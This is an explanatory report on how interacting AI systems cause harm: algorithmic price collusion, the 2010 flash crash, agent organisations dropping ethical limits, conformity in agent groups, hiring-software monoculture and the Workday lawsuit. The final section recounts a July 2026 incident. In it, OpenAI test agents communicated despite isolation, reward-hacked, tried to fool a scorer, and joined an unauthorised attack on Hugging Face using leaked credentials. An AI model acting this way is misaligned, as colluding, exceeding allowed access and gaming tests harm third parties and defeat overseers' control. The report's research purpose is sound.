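For the petrol stations, suppose δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15. A program starts with an estimate of €20,000 both for keeping the price high and for cutting it, which is the value of €1,000 a day for ever at that δ. Keeping the price high earns €1,000 and leads back to the same situation, so that estimate stays at €20,000. A cut earns €1,400, but the rival retaliates, and the best estimate for the situation that follows is only €18,500. The estimate for cutting therefore falls to about €19,850, and the program now favours the high price. The rival's program learns to retaliate by the same method, without anyone writing a rule for it, because once the other station has cut its price, matching the cut earns more than keeping the price high.

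In the simulations, the programs captured 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made over ordinary competition. To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, and the price war usually ended within five to seven periods. More than 95% of such cuts lost money overall. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made retaliation impossible, prices fell almost to the competitive level, so the high prices came from a strategy rather than a failure to learn.

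Few real sellers would wait for this learning to finish. At middle settings it took 850,000 periods on average, which is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily, or 19 months if they change every minute. Prices began to rise much sooner, though. Adding competitors also weakened the effect. Two sellers captured 85% of the possible extra profit, three captured 64% and four captured 56%.

### German petrol stations

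Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany already required stations to disclose their prices, which was meant to help drivers but also lets software detect a rival's price cut almost at once. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these disclosed prices to study what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

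No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how each station set its prices. Two of them explain the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

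Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, assuming that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Adopting the software raised margins much more at stations that had local competitors. If it had raised margins without collusion, by matching prices more closely to demand, a station with no local rival should have gained about as much as any other. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and they rose by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts but not its price rises, a pattern we would expect from tacit collusion.

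The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated the effect at 9% on average, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The data also can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated them through shared data, and the high prices would not be evidence that separate programs learned to collude. There is also some evidence against a general rule from Sweden, where only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak.

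A 40% higher margin raises the price drivers pay by much less than 40%. If a station's margin is 8 cents on a litre that costs €1.40, the price rises by 3.2 cents. Over a billion litres, that adds up to €32 million, spread across millions of people in amounts few would notice. Harm of this kind can be widespread, but it is far from catastrophic.

### Language models that set prices

A language model can learn to price above the competitive level without 850,000 rounds of practice, because it has already read a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that its competitor was a machine. The copies could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly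 reached prices above the competitive level.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the model should protect profit, and another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices over 21 runs each, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues also found that the models' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such statements affected prices, they rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence warning against price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. In a later version of the paper, dated August 2026, they report that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

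Collusion may be easiest between two identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
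| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when agents differed in patience, information or way of learning. Differences in model size didn't weaken it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) similarly found that mixing models from different vendors does not alone reduce collusion, and that a single participant can determine how high prices go. Regulators therefore can't rely on firms buying from different AI companies to prevent collusion, though its collapse with five sellers suggests that ordinary competition policy still works.

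How a firm sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most older learning programs end up competing in such a market. Language models that saw the full history of prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that received only summaries and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods moved towards competition when they faced each other. An inspector who checked only the instructions and the choice of model could miss this difference.

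All these experiments took place in simulated markets with a few sellers, and most did not allow new competitors to enter when prices rose. They show that off-the-shelf models can collude without being instructed to, but they don't show how often deployed models do so.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Pricing programs that respond to each other can keep prices steady for years, but trading programs that do so can move prices faster than anyone can follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices had already fallen more than 4% from the previous day's close, partly because of fears about Greek debt, when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. It recovered most of the sudden fall within half an hour and closed 3.2% down.

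The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. At 2:32 pm, a large investor began using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

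High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon sold the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

A simplified calculation shows how sales in such a loop can keep growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times in the next minute, adding five contracts to the volume. The program sells another 0.45 contracts in response, then 0.2 and so on, for a total of about 1.8 including the first. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the program would sell 1.08 contracts for every one it had sold the minute before, and its sales would grow until something stopped them.

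In effect, the program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This usually works, because busy markets tend to have many willing buyers. But that afternoon the volume came largely from the same contracts passing back and forth while real buyers disappeared.

At 2:45:28 pm, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the futures price began to recover. Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer, because many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a cent a share or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

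The regulators attributed much of the crash to the single large seller. The futures exchange disagreed, noting that this seller made up less than 9% of the volume while prices fell. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. To the extent that his orders contributed, part of the crash was due to misuse, though they could not have caused a collapse without other traders' programs.

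Trading halts now limit how severe a repeat could be. Since 2013, US exchanges have not allowed a share to trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and they pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, with another 15-minute stop at 13% and a halt for the rest of the day at 20%. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds while they could not trade the shares those funds held.

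A halt gives people time to check what is happening, but only a sudden movement triggers one. A petrol price that stays 3 cents too high for a year would not, and neither would a slow build-up of similar positions. Financial authorities worry more about that build-up now that AI does more of the trading.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time when markets are under stress. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, discussed how authorities could monitor such correlated trading. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for AI-driven shocks. According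 to Fish and colleagues, the SEC under Gary Gensler raised a different concern, that trading programs might cooperate for the benefit of a few speculators.

These are warnings about what could happen, and none is based on a crash that AI traders have already caused. The record since 2010 is fairly reassuring about sharp falls lasting minutes. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if many funds had bought the same assets on similar advice, because there might then be good reason for prices to stay down once trading resumed.

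### Companies made of agents

Many businesses now divide work among several language-model agents, each with its own role. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents catch one another's mistakes, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that had led US regulators to take action against real companies. One of these jobs was to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had allegedly done through discriminatory lending.

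In the consulting tasks, an organisation of agents with roles such as director, cost specialist and web-search intern worked together by email to write a proposal. A single agent did the same job after imagining a discussion among those roles. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so misalignment here meant departing from those principles.

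The organisations scored much higher than single agents on business value and much lower on ethics. Single agents led by 2.92 points on a seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused more jobs and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals gave single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and organisations 0.38. Measured in standard deviations, this gap was half as large as the one in the AI grader's scores, but still large.

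The agents' messages suggest that this happened partly because a manager split each job into pieces, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Agents with a wider view sometimes objected, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then dropped the objecting agents from the mailing list.

The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, teams built a news recommender for which false articles attracted more views. One agent proposed a design that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it, even though it had developed a more balanced algorithm. In the other, teams decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The organisations produced most of the cheapest policies, and these also missed the most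 cases.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would expose a conflict, so their results don't show how organisations behave in ordinary work. The ethics gap between organisations and single agents also depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. For GPT-4.1, this was because the single agents already scored badly on ethics.

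The improvement in the consulting tasks left users worse off. With Opus 4.5, the organisation's lead in business value fell from 0.55 to 0.06. If firms use groups of agents for their better results, and those results came partly from dropping ethical limits, some firms will prefer the version that drops them.

### Groups that follow the majority

Agents can also influence one another for the worse when nobody has given them a business goal. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which it wanted to support. They repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

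A single formula predicted the choices well. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chooses A is

½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h its own preference for A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, but if 90% of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. A group that starts with a large enough majority for B will therefore settle with about 94% supporting B, although every member leans towards A. If h were 0.3, the preference would be strong enough to overcome conformity, and the group would return to A. By the formula, the threshold for h when β = 2 is about 0.27.

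De Marzo and colleagues found that a group of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents could get trapped in this way on more than 60% of opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a small version of GPT-5. Outsiders could also trap a group on purpose. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported one side to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept its new opinion. On renewable energy, however, the group returned to its original view even after they had added and removed 225 such agents.

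The experiment is a poor guide to harm. De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it follows its own default opinion, so a group that comes to prefer dogs to cats can count as misaligned. The agents had no memory and no facts to discuss, and the prompt did not include their own previous opinions. They saw only a list of other agents' answers, so following the majority was a fairly natural reading of the task. Agents that could check a claim for themselves might conform less. However, the experiment does identify a way for groups to fail that tests of single agents would miss and that an attacker could exploit without altering any model.

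### Does alignment carry over from parts to wholes?

Großmann cites both experiments for his claim that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a whole. A developer's tests of a single model can justify deploying it only if the model's good behaviour continues when it interacts with other models. Großmann thinks the same problem arises for groups of agents, because even a well-behaved group must work with companies, governments and other groups that have their own incentives. He also cites an experiment in which agents with a shared cooperative goal performed worse together once they could communicate privately.

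Großmann concedes that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were fully aligned. An agent that removes a colleague from the mailing list for raising an ethical objection has itself done something wrong, and so has a reviewer that approves a plan to spread misinformation. We could describe these as individual failures that appeared only in groups because earlier tests never put the agents in that situation. The results for Opus 4.5 fit this description because a change to the individual model removed most of the gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks.

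The example of the two petrol stations is enough to prove the principle, without those experiments, when each agent serves a different owner. If δ were below 0.5, each station's program would do the best it could for its owner by undercutting, and both owners would earn €600 instead of €1,000. Drivers would benefit, but the owners as a group would be worse off, even though each program had served its own owner perfectly.

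Großmann's conclusion is harder to defend when all the agents share one goal. Agents with identical goals and information would have no reason to work against one another. They could still fail to coordinate, like two oncoming drivers who swerve in the same direction, but better communication or a simple convention might fix that. The organisations that Shen and colleagues built failed largely because information did not reach the agent that needed it. So the problem Großmann identifies is more practical than fundamental. Developers should test agents in groups, particularly since agents have already coordinated in a real attack, in July 2026. But the evidence does not show that aligned groups are impossible to build, or that improving individual models is wasted effort.

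### When the owner gets what it wants

A pricing program that earns its owner the highest possible long-run profit is aligned with that owner, just as the debt-collection program that hounds people is aligned with the lender who wants them hounded. Drivers' losses are an externality. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and makes the similar point that one group can have control while another loses it.

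The program may still be misaligned if its owner also wanted to compete fairly. Many companies tell their staff not to fix prices. If such a company's program settles into tacit collusion, it has departed from what the company already intended, even if nobody wrote that intention into the program's instructions. But the company profits by not checking whether the program colludes. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

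Competition law has trouble with these cases because it mostly depends on finding an agreement. Clark and Ershov note that tacit collusion between programs would not break the law in most countries, since the firms never communicate. A company that installs such software has only decided how to set its own prices. Firms that share one model raise a further difficulty, because a common supplier can connect them even if they never speak.

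Authorities can test pricing software for collusion more easily than they can test human sellers, whose reasons for keeping a price high are hard to prove. They can run a program in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price, and see whether the program retaliates, much as Calvano and colleagues did. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would have to copy the firm's whole set-up, including the data the program receives and how often it can change the price. The test would also need realistic rivals, because a program that competes against one opponent may collude with another.

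## Hiring decisions that depend on the same few models

Employers that screen job applicants with the same software can do harm because every copy makes the same mistakes. This can happen without the systems interacting, unlike pricing programs, which raise prices by reacting to one another. Researchers use the term monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of a single variety.

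Suppose a suitable person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects suitable applicants 20% of the time. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model to judge the same résumé, the chance is 1 in 5.

Among a million such applicants, the employers make about two million wrong rejections in either case. When the mistakes are independent, probably nobody is rejected by all ten employers. With the shared model, 200,000 people are rejected by all ten and the other 800,000 pass every screening. An auditor who examined any one employer would find a 20% error rate in both cases. But missing two interviews out of ten does an applicant little harm, while missing all ten can keep her out of work. Applying to an eleventh employer won't help if it has bought the same software.

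### How better software can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can end up with worse staff by sharing hiring software, even when it is more accurate than their own recruiters.

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with software from a single vendor. The recruiters make independent mistakes, while the software gives both firms the same ranking. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

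For example, suppose Ada is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Carl 1. Evaluators usually rank them correctly but sometimes overlook Ada and put her last. A recruiter does this 20% of the time and the software only 10%. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 5.82 | 5.51 |
| Firm uses the software | 6.31 | 5.55 |

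Each firm does better with the software, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and the value of the average hire falls from 5.82 to 5.55. Two recruiters both overlook Ada only 4% of the time, but the software overlooks her 10% of the time, and then neither firm hires her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give two conditions under which such a trap must exist. First, when two equally accurate evaluators disagree about who is best, an evaluator's first choice must be better on average than its second, so that the firm hiring second gains from an independent opinion. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when its rival is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate software that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them worse off in total.

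Much better software helps everyone. In the example, the trap exists only if the software overlooks Ada between 4% and about 10.5% of the time. If it overlooks her less often, both firms gain from sharing it. If it overlooks her more often, a firm whose rival had the software would keep its recruiter.

Whether the conditions hold also depends on the kind of errors evaluators make. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, the evaluator picks candidates one at a time and is more likely to pick better candidates first. The first condition never holds in this model, and monoculture makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking.

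The losses in the paper's numerical examples are small: about 4% in one with three candidates, and a drop in each firm's average from 0.552 to 0.551 in one with three firms and four candidates. Larger losses are possible in theory, particularly if a bad hire costs a firm more than he produces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss possible in a related kind of hiring market when firms follow the same advice. It concludes that monoculture does "not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare in that market, but does not settle whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Employers therefore seem to have little to fear in ordinary times, but applicants have more, because the same people can keep being rejected even when the market produces almost as much in total.

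### How often different models make the same mistake

Employers that buy from different vendors may still reject the same people if the vendors' models are alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. The researchers found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation, but results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

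Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they checked whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
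| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. The models an employer would most want to buy were therefore also the most alike in their mistakes.

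Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which often have one tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats every wrong answer as equally likely to be chosen.

The researchers also had 20 models from five companies, none newer than 2024, rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated a quarter of these 1,800 pairs by hand. When one model rated an applicant higher than the human had, others tended to do so too, with a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because the calculation compares every model with the same human score. If that score is too low, all the models will seem to have rated the applicant too high. If the human ratings were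 as noisy as the models', the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models shared no errors.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

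The harm depends on how many of the excluded people were suitable, which this simulation didn't measure. Those percentages alone don't show it, because twenty firms with perfect judgment would all interview the same best quarter and also shut out 75%.

In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs at different firms. When all the firms used one model, the people who got jobs liked them better on average, because applicants the model ranked highly had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one when all firms used the same model, and seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. This helps applicants who have little time to apply, but people the model wrongly ranked low can't do much about it by applying to more firms.

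Thirty people go without a job in this simulation however the firms choose, but if the firms keep sharing one model, the same people are likely to go without each time. For employers, sharing one randomly chosen model was the worst of the arrangements that used language models. They did best with a mix of the newest models, even though the mistakes of those models were more alike than those of a random mix, so accuracy can outweigh diversity.

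### The case against Workday

Workday, a US company that sells personnel software, counts two-thirds of the Fortune 500 as customers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours.

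Mobley and the others in the suit allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about its customers' current staff. If so, the software treats resemblance to those employees as a sign that an applicant would be good at the job, and it would favor younger applicants at a company with few older workers. Workday disputes this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that the tools look only at qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring. But hiding an applicant's race from the software doesn't guarantee neutrality, because other details can reveal race. For example, Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college.

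No court has found that the software discriminates. The rulings so far mostly concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. In July 2024, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. The court allowed the claim of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

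In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim together (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At this stage, the applicants needed little more than plausible allegations. Lin reasoned that whether the AI disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for all of them, even if employers weigh its recommendations differently.

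Private suits like this one now matter more. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

Workday lost three further arguments in 2026. In March Lin held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, according to HR Dive. In June she let claims under California law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also threw out a new race claim and a new theory that treated Workday as an employer, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley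 v. Workday, Inc*.

Arguing that the group would be too large, Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that people submitted more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. None of these figures measures how many people the AI turned away, since employers can switch the AI features off and most applicants for any job fail anyway.

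The 2024 figures work out to one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, about 1 in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offer through bad luck alone, and the proportion would be much higher among weaker candidates. With so many applicants, some will have records like Mobley's even if the software is fair. His record is a reason to investigate the software, but it can't show that it is biased.

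In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which would let them sue on behalf of other applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that the case concerns three different features, which two companies built with different training data and each customer configures for itself. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

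This last point weakens the plaintiffs' personal accounts more than their central claim. People joined the suit because employers had turned them down, so we would expect rejections from both groups of employers whether or not the software is biased. It would be more informative to compare how older and younger applicants fared at the 112 employers before and after each switched the feature on.

If Workday's features vary as much as it says, there is also less monoculture than its customer list suggests, since ten employers with the same supplier may be using three different tools or none. If the tools do score older people lower, they are misaligned by Workday's own account that they assess only qualifications. But even a victory for the plaintiffs would not solve all of the monoculture problem. Software that misreads an unusual job title could lead every employer that uses it to reject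 the same person for a reason unrelated to age, race, sex or disability, and discrimination law would usually give that person no claim.

### Shared software compared with recruiters

Without the software, employers would rely more on human recruiters, who have biases of their own. For decades, researchers have sent employers near-identical applications under different names, and they have repeatedly found racial discrimination. Recruiters who share a prejudice also make correlated mistakes, so the figure of 1 in 10 million is too low for them.

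A model that is less biased than human recruiters can still shut more people out of every job. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects a suitable older applicant 60% of the time, with decisions that are otherwise independent. If the employers instead share a model that wrongly rejects her 10% of the time and makes the same decision for all of them, her average number of wrong rejections falls from six to one. But her chance of being rejected by all ten rises from 0.6% to 10%. The recruiters would each have to reject her almost 80% of the time to shut her out as often as the model does. In this example, most suitable older applicants would be better off with the model, but one in ten would be much worse off.

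Shared software is also easier to test and repair. An auditor can submit the same résumé a thousand times, changing only the graduation year, which would be impractical with a human recruiter. A vendor can correct a fault in every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of recruiters would take years and might not work.

An audit of one employer can miss a fault in a hiring model that several employers share. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but as Kim and colleagues point out, researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms use the same one. A vendor also has less reason to look for faults if the people its software wrongly rejects never find out about the mistake.

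Employers could limit the damage without finding the fault. Jain, Creel and Wilson, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that when machine learning is used to allocate something scarce, the allocation should be randomised. For example, if each of the ten employers interviewed a random tenth of the people whom the model had rejected, a wrongly rejected applicant would have a 65% chance of at least one interview. The drawback is that employers would also interview more people whom the model had rejected correctly.

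Those interviews would also help show whether shared software does more good than harm. Employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so they can't tell which rejections were mistakes, but interviewing a random sample of those applicants would let them estimate how many were. Researchers could then follow the same applicants across many employers and count how many suitable people are rejected everywhere, both when recruiters screen them and when shared software does. If the software lowers that number, especially among groups that recruiters treat badly, its smaller bias outweighs the effect of monoculture. If the number rises while each employer's error rate falls, applicants are in the position of the older woman with the ten employers, and somebody has to decide whether the gain to most of them justifies the loss to the rest.

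Workday could begin such a count with data it already hosts. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday told the court that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with their consent, look up the scores. It could count the people who scored "low" with every employer they tried, and use graduation years to check whether older applicants were overrepresented among them. Its contracts forbid it to open applicants' confidential data without a court order, so it may not do this unless Judge Lin requires it.

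## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, during an OpenAI security test, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though the company meant to keep them apart. The agents were copies of two OpenAI models. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person told them to do it. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

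Two accounts published on 26 August give most of the detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report by the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. These chains of thought are the main evidence of what the agents "believed" or "wanted".

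### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to judge how much damage a model could do if someone misused it, so it ran this one without some of the safeguards in its products.

Some of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that none of its models had ever solved.

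On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer, but they all shared an internal store of software. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a note there asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

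Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carries a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, pointed out that the benchmark's public code does include one, so the agents' mistake was reasonable.

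The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the early explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. The investigators didn't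 have time to check these classifications.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

### How cheating on a test became an attack

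The attack began as reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. AI models often do this, usually in small ways such as looking up an answer online. But OpenAI found that it had rewarded more serious forms during training. In one case, it told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

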